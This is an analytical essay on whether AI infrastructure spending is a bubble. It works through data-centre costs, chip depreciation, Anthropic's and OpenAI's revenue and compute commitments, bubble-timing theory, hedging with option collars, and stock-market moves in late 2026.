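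AI agents are the other main candidate. A chatbot answers a question once, whereas an agent may read dozens of files, write a program, test it and try again, producing tokens at every step. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and that systems of several agents used about 15 times as many. If compute per token falls tenfold while a customer moves from a chat to a system of several agents, the customer needs 50% more compute. Agents also don't have to wait for a person to type, so the number of people and the hours in their day no longer limit use.

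Cuban's forecast that use will grow as expected may already include agents, since he runs several himself. The question is then whether the hyperscalers have underestimated demand from agents. 中财网 reported in December that some trackers had seen growth in token use and AI spending slow, but optimists quoted in the same article expected self-improving AI to speed up the growth in computing again.

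Some future AI use may also bypass the data centres. As small models improve, a phone or laptop can handle more requests on its own chip. A translation that runs on a phone adds to AI use but needs no data centre, so total use could grow quickly while data centres lose some of their simplest work. Long agent tasks and high-quality video are harder to move to a phone because they need more memory and power than it has.

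### Sites that stand empty for other reasons

A data centre can sit idle even when demand for computing is high. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that two new ones in Santa Clara, California, were empty because the local utility could not yet supply enough electricity. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked buildings with power to run them.

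Kress told analysts in November 2026 that before Nvidia ships chips, it checks that the customer's building can receive them and that the project is funded. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year purchases of memory. If construction falls behind, chips could pile up faster than customers can install them, a risk that 中财网 also raised. Nvidia is trying to shorten the work on site by having partners assemble the equipment in containers at the factory. It predicts that installation could take as little as 14 days instead of six months, but only where power, cooling and network connections are ready.

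Neighbours can stop a project. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, opponents blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. People object to the noise, the water use and the effect on electricity bills. Blocking a project reduces the future supply of computing, which makes a glut less likely, but the company that bought the land may still lose money.

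An empty data centre is weak evidence for Cuban's claim until someone finds out why it is empty. If it lacks electricity, rents for chips that are already running should stay high. If customers have gone, rents should also fall at nearby sites, including those with plenty of power. The building's lender may lose money either way, but only a loss of customers would fit Cuban's forecast.

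## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

A data centre can be fully used and still lose money. Its customers have to pay enough to cover the cost of the chips before they wear out or go out of date, to cover the cost of the building over a longer period, and to give the owner a return for taking the risk.

### What one year of building has to earn

The hyperscalers plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Suppose 60% of that ($444 billion) buys chips that last five years, 40% ($296 billion) buys buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, and investors want a return of 10% a year. Recovering the cost then works like repaying a loan at 10% in equal yearly instalments:

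yearly cash needed = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the required return and n is the life of the asset in years. The chips require $117 billion a year and the buildings $35 billion, or $152 billion together. Revenue has to be higher, because the owner also pays for electricity, staff and repairs. If half of revenue is left after those running costs, the data centres need about $304 billion a year in revenue for the first five years, after which they need new chips.

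| Life of the chips | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $213bn | $427bn |
| 5 years | $152bn | $304bn |
| 6 years | $137bn | $273bn |

The result depends heavily on running costs. If 60% of revenue is left after paying them, the five-year case requires revenue of $253 billion instead of $304 billion. If only 40% is left, it requires $380 billion. Assuming equal instalments also makes repayment look easier than it is, because an old chip earns less than a new one. If a chip's earnings fall by 20% a year, the chips have to bring in about $167 billion in the first year instead of $117 billion.

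The $740 billion includes spending on things other than AI. Amazon's share covers warehouses, robots and satellites, and some ordinary cloud computing would need new machines even without AI. If three-quarters of the total is for AI, the revenue needed falls to about $228 billion. That revenue can also come from sources other than selling AI. Meta, which has no large cloud business, hopes to recover most of its spending by using AI to sell more advertising.

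But $304 billion a year would cover only one year's building. If the hyperscalers spent $740 billion every year, they would need about $1.5 trillion of yearly revenue by the fifth year to cover all five years' spending. New data centres also take time to open, so revenue in autumn 2026 is better compared with the $410 billion spent in 2025. By the same method, covering that spending would take about $168 billion of revenue a year.

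### How long a chip lasts

In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over as long as six years in their accounts, and Meta over five and a half. That year Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the speed of AI development as a reason.

Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that these useful lives were too long, because Nvidia releases better chips every year or two. He put the true life at two to three years and estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If companies spread the cost of $444 billion of chips over six years, they record an expense of $74 billion a year, compared with $148 billion a year over three years. The longer life adds $74 billion to profit before tax in each of the first three years. If the chips are worthless after those three years, the companies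 have to write off the remaining $222 billion.

The choice doesn't change free cash flow, because the company spent the money when it bought the chips. Burry's accusation is therefore about reported profits and the share prices that investors justify with those profits. It matters for repayment only if the chips stop earning revenue after three years.

Older AI chips have stayed in use so far. In late 2025, Nvidia's Ampere chips were still in heavy use, and Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said Google's own seven- and eight-year-old chips were fully in use too. Burry replied that a chip can be in use without being profitable, much as an airline may fly an old plane only on the busiest days of the year.

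Rental prices are evidence against part of his objection. At the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented out 80% of the time brings in about $19,000 a year. Its electricity costs perhaps $1,000 a year, and the chip cost roughly $30,000 new. Owners still have good reason to keep their H100s running four years after the first ones shipped.

That evidence comes from a period of shortage, though, and rents fell in November. Companies also bought far fewer chips in 2020 and 2022 than they are buying now, so nobody has yet had to find uses for several hundred billion dollars' worth of five-year-old chips. A three-year life looks too pessimistic for chips bought in 2022, but whether six years is right for those bought in 2026 depends on how scarce computing is in 2031.

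### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the best figures, because it had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second and $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These quarterly figures are unaudited, but they are revenue booked under normal accounting rules.

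The larger number in headlines is a run rate, which annualizes revenue from a short recent period. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. The result was about $81 billion at the end of October. Multiplying the third quarter's booked revenue by four gives $68 billion.

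Neither number is a year's revenue. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If it earns at the $81 billion annual rate throughout the fourth quarter, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion. A run rate is useful for a fast-growing company because it is more current than annual revenue, but one unusually busy month inflates it. Anthropic warned investors that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

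OpenAI is private, so its figures come from leaks. Its revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But at the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, and its performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

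Leaked run rates may be unreliable. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, or $5.8 billion a month. Revenue for the whole quarter was $10 billion, so if September had brought in $5.8 billion, July and August could have averaged only $2.1 billion. A jump that large is hard to believe, so the $70 billion may have included signed contracts that customers had not yet started to pay for, or it may have been wrong.

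| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| The same multiplied by four | $68bn | $40bn |
| Latest run rate | $81bn (end of October) | About $50bn (end of November) |
| Spending commitments, mostly computing | $901bn, up to 2045 | About $750bn, up to about 2030 |

#### Whether the laboratories make money

Whether Anthropic made a profit in the third quarter depends on which costs are counted. It reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly from a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares. Its operating loss, which excludes such items, was $567 million. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion, which leaves out the cost of shares given to staff and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

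The adjusted figure overstates profit, because a company that stopped giving its engineers shares would have to pay them more cash. Adding back only the donation charge gives an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Anthropic's revenue therefore now roughly covers the cost of serving its customers and developing its next models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and notes its cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He adds that it has raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand.

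But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because the company rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice. Such computing costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If it had cost half as much, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.9 billion even after the donation charge.

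The multi-year contracts solve that problem, but they could leave Anthropic paying for computing it doesn't use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the company had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by November, nearly all for computing, and that some require payment even if it uses less than it ordered. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027. Another $381 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year.

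Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion and its other costs took 30% of it. The remaining $57 billion would fall $60 billion a year short of those payments, and the $146.6 billion of cash and credit Anthropic had in September would run out little more than two years after the larger payments began. Anthropic therefore can't afford to stop growing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) also contrasts the company's fast-growing business with its fast-growing commitments. Since then, Anthropic has also raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), which is based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

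OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. By 박's account, it loses far more on less revenue, and its commitments of $750 billion fall due sooner. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Journal as saying that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, which gives it time. But its commitments average close to $190 billion a year over roughly four years, almost four times its current revenue.

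### Counting the money once

If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for the computing, the two companies report $160 of sales between them, although the customer spent only $100. Adding the laboratories' $131 billion of run rates to the cloud companies' AI sales likewise counts some of the same money twice.

One way to avoid it is to count only what data centre owners receive, and then ask where their customers got the money. Ehsan reported that third-quarter revenue rose 39% to $45.98 billion at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and 103% at Google Cloud. Google Cloud had earned $15.2 billion a year earlier, so the two together took in about $28.5 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025. At that rate, the increase would be $114 billion over a year.

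Microsoft's total revenue rose 19% and Meta's 26%, which adds another $28 billion a quarter. Some of that growth would have happened without new AI data centres. If half of it is due to them, the four companies gained about $170 billion of yearly revenue, almost exactly what they need to pay for their 2025 building. The match is partly luck, since assuming a different share for Microsoft and Meta would move the total by tens of billions of dollars. It still suggests that revenue was not hopelessly behind spending in autumn 2026. To pay for the 2026 building as well, the next yearly gain has to be nearly twice as large.

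The source of the payers' money is harder to establish. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic, and Ehsan notes that some of what they invest comes back to them as cloud spending. Amazon doesn't disclose how much of AWS's growth comes from Anthropic. Because Anthropic roughly breaks even, its revenue from customers could now cover most of that spending. OpenAI relies much more on investors to pay for its computing, so the cloud revenue it generates could shrink if they became less willing to fund it, even if the public used ChatGPT as much as before.

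Order backlogs, such as Alphabet's $567.7 billion of signed contracts, have the same weakness. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud is about $121.3 billion, so if all of it is in that backlog, one customer accounts for a fifth of the total. Microsoft said that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion backlog at the end of 2025. These contracts are good evidence of what the laboratories expect to need, but not of whether they will be able to pay, which depends on their own customers.

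### What customers get for their money

Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September, compared with just over 950 a year earlier. About 250 spent more than $10 million. It also reported a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group spent nine times as much as they had a year before. An increase that large suggests that many of them found the software useful once they had tried it, although companies do sometimes waste money on fashionable software.

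Surveys of ordinary companies are much less encouraging. In the accounting firm PwC's January 2026 global survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and only 12% had seen both. The economists Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

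Both findings can be true, because a few thousand heavy users can produce most of the revenue while the typical firm gets little benefit. The surveys also cover 2025 and earlier, when the models were weaker, and executives may not notice small gains. But spending does not prove a return. A bank that spends $10 million on AI because its rivals do may cut that spending when its finance director asks what it achieved.

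The executives in the second survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years. In the United States, whose economy produces about $31 trillion a year, that would be worth around $430 billion. American customers alone would have to pay out 70% of that gain to supply the $304 billion needed to repay the 2026 building, which is unlikely because they buy AI to keep most of the benefit. The same percentage gain across a world economy of about $120 trillion would be worth $1.7 trillion, and $304 billion is less than a fifth of that. Repaying one year's building is plausible on those terms, but repaying five such years would take nearly all of the gain.

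Some signs suggest that customers are watching what they spend on AI. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. OpenAI's individual and business customers both increased their spending by less than it expected in October and November, according to 박, whose sources blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model. Some of those customers may have moved to a competitor, which hurts OpenAI but not the industry, but if they decided they were already paying enough, that is a problem for every company that sells AI.

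### The sceptics and the optimists

Ed Zitron thinks AI revenue will never repay the spending. In *Hyperscale Normalization* (2026), he argues that technology companies and financial markets no longer create value and only manage appearances, partly because nobody suffers for being wrong. His example is Adam Neumann, who raised another $350 million after WeWork collapsed. That explains how investors could keep funding a bad business, but it is not evidence that AI is a bad business.

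Zitron has long argued that AI labs lose money on what they sell and have no route to profit. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 contradicts it as a claim about all labs. It is still a strong argument about OpenAI, and Anthropic's one profitable quarter doesn't settle the question, since the company made a loss in the next.

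Paul Kedrosky, an American investor and writer, makes a narrower case that is harder to dismiss. He contrasts short-lived AI chips with railways and optical fibre, which lasted long enough for later owners to use. He also notes that ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, while every AI answer uses computing that somebody has to pay for. Sales can therefore grow fast without profit doing the same. Consistent with this, Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter while its adjusted profit hardly moved.

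The best-known optimist is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. When analysts raised the question of a bubble in November 2025, he said that "from our vantage point, we see something very different". He argued that demand comes from more than chatbots, because companies are also moving ordinary data processing from older processors to Nvidia's chips and using AI to choose the advertisements and videos people see. If he is right, part of the $740 billion replaces spending that would have happened anyway, and part of the return appears as higher advertising sales that nobody labels as AI revenue.

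Huang sells the chips, so his judgement of demand needs support from the buyers' financial results. Meta's 26% revenue growth provides some support, but a strong year for advertising could also explain it, and Meta's costs are growing faster than its revenue.

The laboratories argue that today's figures understate what better models will earn. OpenAI said it was at an early stage of realising the technology's economic potential, and pointed to its cybersecurity products and its advertising business, which has reached a pace of $3 billion a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also reported that OpenAI had hopes for both. A year of advertising revenue at that pace would cover less than a week of OpenAI's average yearly commitments.

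AI models have kept improving, though critics of the laboratories often argued that they had stopped. Zitron asked in March 2024 whether AI had already peaked, and many commentators said it had when GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic then announced that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically faster progress due to AI, though it based this on the models it expects to build.

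Better models give customers more reason to pay, but they also shorten the time in which each model, and perhaps each chip, has to earn back its cost, so rapid progress doesn't settle whether revenue will repay the spending. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. On that view, no lab can save money by skipping a generation of models. OpenAI's two flat months after one weak release show how quickly customers respond.

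## What investors can do when they cannot date a crash

An investor who thinks AI shares are overpriced still has to decide when to act, and Cuban gave no date for a crash. That omission is defensible, because if informed investors could agree on a date, they would bring the crash forward by selling early. If traders knew that prices would collapse on 1 June, they would sell on 31 May. Their selling would move the collapse to 31 May, so they would sell on 30 May instead, and so on back to the present. A bubble can therefore last only while nobody is sure when it will end.

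### Why informed traders keep buying

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, economists then at Princeton University, modeled this uncertainty in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). In the model, a share price rises quickly and, from some unknown date, exceeds what the company is worth. Professional traders discover the overpricing one after another, but none knows how many others found out earlier. No trader is big enough to burst the bubble alone, so the price collapses only when enough of them have sold.

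A trader who sells too early misses the remaining gains, and one who sells too late suffers the crash. The best moment to sell comes when

h > (g − r) ÷ β

Here h is the chance of a crash in the next month, g is the monthly rise in the price, r is the monthly interest on a safe investment, and β is the fraction of the price lost in a crash. If a share rises 2% a month, safe investments pay 0.4% and a crash would take 40% off the price, the trader should hold until the monthly risk of a crash exceeds 4% (1.6 ÷ 40). A steady risk of 4% a month adds up to a 39% chance of a crash within a year. An investor can therefore rationally own a share that he or she believes is overpriced and quite likely to crash.

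The model also explains why minor news can cause a large fall. Everyone sees the news at once, so each trader can guess that others will use it as a signal to sell. If too few sell, the price recovers and those who sold may buy again. Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management described something similar after the rebound of late November 2026, when he told Reuters that fast-moving investors who had left technology shares might be "forced to chase back in" (*Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026).

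None of this makes Cuban's claim more likely to be true, since someone who was wrong about a bubble could not name a date for a crash either.

In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel looked for this behaviour in the quarterly filings of 53 American hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. Technology shares made up more of the managers' portfolios than of the overall market, and the managers reduced their holdings of many individual shares before those shares fell. The filings do not show short positions (bets on a fall), so some managers may have been more cautious than they looked. But the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts always sell what is overpriced.

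Staying out of the dot-com boom was costly. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management avoided expensive technology shares, and poor returns and withdrawals shrank its assets from about $22 billion to about $6 billion. On 30 March 2000, 20 days after the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson announced that the fund would close. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, bought technology shares and held them too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, comparing the boom to a baseball game.

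### The cost of being early

On 5 December 1996, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan asked in a speech how anyone could tell when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite closed that day at about 1,300. It nearly quadrupled to a peak of 5,049 on 10 March 2000, then fell to a low of 1,114 on 9 October 2002, 14% below its level on the day of the speech.

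| What an investor did with $100 in December 1996 | Result by March 2000 | Result by October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it in the Nasdaq | $388 | $86 |
| Sold and bought Treasury bills | About $117 | About $128 |
| Put half in each | About $253 | About $107 |
| Bet $100 on a fall in the Nasdaq | A loss of $288 | A gain of $14 |

These figures leave out dividends, tax and trading costs. The investor who sold did not pull ahead of the one who stayed until September 2001, almost five years after the speech. The investor who bet on a fall would probably never have collected the $14, because the Nasdaq had doubled by the spring of 1999, enough to wipe out a $100 stake, and a broker would have demanded more cash long before then.

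Greenspan's warning is also a favourable example for selling early, because a crash followed. Someone who sells during a boom that doesn't end in a crash may never be able to buy back at a lower price.

### Staying, selling, betting and diversifying

Mike Novogratz recommends staying invested, although he calls AI the "biggest bubble of our lifetime". He runs Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency company that also leases data centre space to CoreWeave, so he has a financial interest in the boom. According to Tiarsmith (2026) in *Billionaire CEO*, he said in early October that bubbles end spectacularly and that this one was not yet spectacular enough. His signals to leave the market were shares and the dollar falling together, a jump in bond yields, and foreign investors selling US government bonds.

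The traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model follow this strategy, but it is harder than it sounds. By 19 October Tiarsmith judged that two of the three signals had appeared, citing inflation of 3.7%, a 6% fall in Nvidia and higher odds of an interest rate rise. None of these is exactly what Novogratz said he was watching for, so his followers would have had to decide for themselves whether each one counted.

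Selling protects an investor from a crash but requires a second decision about when to buy back. The Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies listed on the Nasdaq, rose more than 6% on 23 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Anyone who had sold on the previous trading day missed that gain. Tax can matter even more. An American who bought a share for $20 and sells it at $100 might owe $16 at a 20% rate, so the price has to fall 16% before the remaining $84 buys the share back. Investors who wait can at least earn more interest than when rates were near zero, since two-year government bonds yielded 4.8% in early December.

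Investors can lose the most by betting on a fall. A short seller who borrows a share and sells it for $100 can gain at most $100, if the company fails, but loses $200 if the price triples. Buying a put option limits the loss to its cost, but the option expires. An investor who is right about the bubble still loses that full cost if the crash comes a month after the option expires.

Diversifying means holding other investments so that no single forecast has to be right. In Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026), David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management urged investors to diversify their AI holdings. That day the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, said that its staff were modelling three outcomes for AI, from a productivity boom to a disappointing payoff that drags down share prices. An investor who cannot tell which outcome will happen has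 good reason to own some investments that would do well in each.

An index fund provides less of this protection than many owners assume. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5% even though more of its stocks rose than fell, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain for* (2026). The largest companies make up so much of the index that a fall in a few of them outweighs gains in hundreds of others.

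Spreading money across industries did not help on 5 November, when all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell. Holding some bonds can help more. On 20 November the S&P 500 lost 3.7%, while the ten-year Treasury yield dropped by as much as 0.14 percentage points, which raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1.1%. A portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in those bonds would have lost about 1.8%. But bonds fall with shares when investors worry about rising interest rates, and a diversified investor also earns less if the AI boom continues.

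### Cuban's own hedge

A hedge lets an investor keep the shares and pay for protection against a fall. Cuban first tried this after Yahoo paid him in stock for Broadcast.com. By his own account in July 2026, he bet against an index of internet shares and lost tens of millions of dollars because the shares kept rising. His Yahoo shares were presumably rising too, so his total wealth may not have shrunk. But a short position requires cash as soon as prices rise, and a gain on shares provides none until the owner sells them.

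He then put a collar on the Yahoo shares by buying a put, which set a minimum selling price, and selling a call with a higher strike price to pay for it.

According to the usual accounts, Cuban had 14.6 million Yahoo shares worth about $95 each, along with a put at about $85 and a call at about $205, both with around three years to run. These terms come from later retellings of a private contract, but they are consistent with the other known facts. The shares were worth about $1.39 billion in total, a plausible stake for a co-founder of a company that sold for $5.7 billion. The prices also fit Yahoo's history after adjusting for its two-for-one share split in February 2000. Yahoo traded at around $190 in the autumn of 1999, or $95 after the split.

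The standard Black-Scholes formula gives a value of about $27 for the put and about $28 for the call, assuming 6% interest and price swings of 70% a year, which is realistic for an internet share in 1999. Cuban could therefore have bought the protection for almost no cash.

If S is Yahoo's share price when the options expire and N is the number of shares, the holding is worth

V = N × [S + max(85 − S, 0) − max(S − 205, 0)]

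The first "max" term is what the put pays if the price is below $85, and the second is what Cuban gives up if the price is above $205.

| Yahoo's share price at expiry | Value without the collar | Value with the collar |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $438 million | $1,241 million |
| $95 | $1,387 million | $1,387 million |
| $300 | $4,380 million | $2,993 million |

Yahoo closed at $237.50 on 3 January 2000, on the same split-adjusted basis, so Cuban had given up some of the gain at the peak. By September 2001 the price was about $8, and the shares alone were worth less than $120 million, compared with the $1,241 million that the put guaranteed at expiry.

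Cuban based both hedges on the same opinion about internet shares, but only the first left him worse off for being early. For the collar, he needed to know only that a crash might come within about three years, not which month it would happen.

#### What a collar costs now

Few investors are in Cuban's position. He had nearly all his wealth in one share and was already rich, so he could give up further gains to protect what he had. Banks will also write a custom contract for a holding of more than $1 billion. Ordinary investors have to use exchange-traded options, which usually cover 100 shares each, so someone with 30 Nvidia shares cannot hedge them exactly. Many companies also forbid senior staff to hedge company shares, and American tax law can treat a collar whose two prices are very close as a sale.

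Protection for volatile shares is expensive. Take an AI share that costs $100, with interest at 5% and price swings of 50% a year, which is a low assumption for Nvidia after November 2026. By the Black-Scholes formula, a one-year put that lets the owner sell the share for $90 costs about $12. It limits the owner's total loss over the year, including the price of the put, to about 22% of the holding. At swings of 60%, the put costs about $15.

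The owner could pay for the $12 put by selling a call with a strike price of about $130, giving up any gain above 30%. A three-year collar with a $90 put raises the cap to about $183, still below Cuban's, which let his shares more than double. Real prices are often worse for the owner than the formula's, because many investors bid up puts to protect themselves against a crash.

### Signs of a turn, and their false alarms

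Investors who stay in the market usually hope for a sign that it is time to leave. Several appeared in the autumn of 2026, but most had harmless explanations.

| Sign | What would suggest a real turn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New AI debt | Lenders turn away even strong borrowers | Strong borrowers may simply wait, as they did in September before borrowing recovered |
| Capital spending plans | Hyperscalers cut orders because they lack customers | Shortages of power can delay spending while demand stays high |
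| Chip rental prices | Rents fall for all kinds of chips and lengths of contract | An export order or a newer chip can lower some rents |
| AI laboratories' revenue | Sales stall across the industry | Customers may have moved to a rival |
| New listings | Investors refuse to buy new AI shares | The seller may have set the price too high |
| Volatility index | Fear stays high for months | A political shock can push it up for a few days |

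Chip rental prices can help explain a cut in spending or an empty data centre. If rental prices fall too, there are probably too few customers, which is the outcome Cuban fears.

Anthropic's share price shows how quickly one sign can reverse. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and its shares briefly fell below the offer price the next week. On 30 November they rose 15.9%, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026).

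The volatility index, or VIX, uses option prices to measure how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days. It jumped 70% on 5 November to 28.18, its highest close since March, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). An investor who sold the S&P 500 at that day's close could have bought it back for 6% less on 20 November, but by 1 December the S&P 500 was above the level at which they had sold.

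Abreu and Brunnermeier's model implies another problem with waiting for a clear sign. Everyone else can see the sign too, so prices may fall before most people can act on it. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% on 5 November.

### What AI shares did after Cuban spoke

Cuban did not predict the market's peak. The S&P 500 had set its record on 6 October (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026*, 2026), nearly three weeks before the episode came out. An index of chip shares had peaked even earlier, in June, and was still more than 20% below that record on 27 October, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 IPO 기대에 뉴욕증시 이틀째 상승⋯나스닥 1.18%↑*.

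정 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 상장 신청에 뉴욕증시 상승⋯나스닥 0.83%↑* that share prices rose on the day of the episode because Anthropic had filed to go public. Prices then swung widely for six weeks.

| Close on | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nasdaq since 26 October | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | 7,677 | 26,169 | – | Anthropic files to go public |
| 5 November | 7,354 | 24,315 | −7.1% | Democrats' gains in the midterm elections raise fears of limits on data centres |
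| 12 November | 7,592 | 25,366 | −3.1% | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 22,618 | −13.6% | Reports that regulators are examining Nvidia's accounting |
| 1 December | 7,404 | 24,800 | −5.2% | AI shares continue to recover |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 24,187 | −7.6% | OpenAI's revenue falls behind its target |

By 20 November, Nvidia had lost more than 40% since 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). That day, the American investment podcast *The Compound and Friends* released *The AI Bubble Already Popped with Jenny Harrington and Bryn Talkington*. Three weeks earlier, in Hof's *On theCUBE Pod* (2026), theCUBE Research analyst Dave Vellante had made the milder claim that the bubble was letting out a little air, which he considered healthy.

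Some optimists were just as quick to declare the danger over. The Nasdaq fell 2.4% three days after the technology analyst Luke Lango told Xinhua on 1 December, "When bad headlines stop producing new lows, sellers are running out of ammunition."

Whether the bubble has burst depends partly on which shares one looks at. The Nasdaq-100 ended November only about 14% below its October peak and still up 7.2% for the year, far from the 40% industry-wide fall that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash. Nvidia fell by more than 40%, but it is only one company, and it recovered part of the loss within days. The companies that depend most on borrowing or on OpenAI have done worse. On 4 December Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and CoreWeave fell about 12%. SoftBank went from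 a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one day of trading in Tokyo.

The wider market's fall so far is unremarkable. The S&P 500 fell 4.9% between 26 October and 4 December. With annual volatility of 16%, which is about normal, a fall at least that large should occur in roughly one in seven six-week periods. Reuters reported that the index was heading for its worst November since 2008, but that ranking compares only Novembers, and the index lost about 2.6% that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

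The absence of a crash is equally weak evidence against Cuban's claim. If the crashes that followed about half of the booms Greenwood and colleagues studied were spread evenly over two years, only about 3% of the booms would crash in any given six weeks. So even if AI shares are in a bubble of that kind, six weeks would probably pass without a crash.

Several of the falls had little to do with Cuban's argument. He did not predict an election result or a resignation at Nvidia. When Huang resigned, Nvidia fell 4.3% but its competitor AMD rose 5.9%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026), so investors were moving money between chip makers that day rather than giving up on AI. OpenAI's missed target and the higher cost of borrowing are closer to what he warned about.

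A rebound would not settle the matter either. After the dot-com peak, the Nasdaq rose 35% between late May and mid-July 2000, then lost 74% by October 2002.
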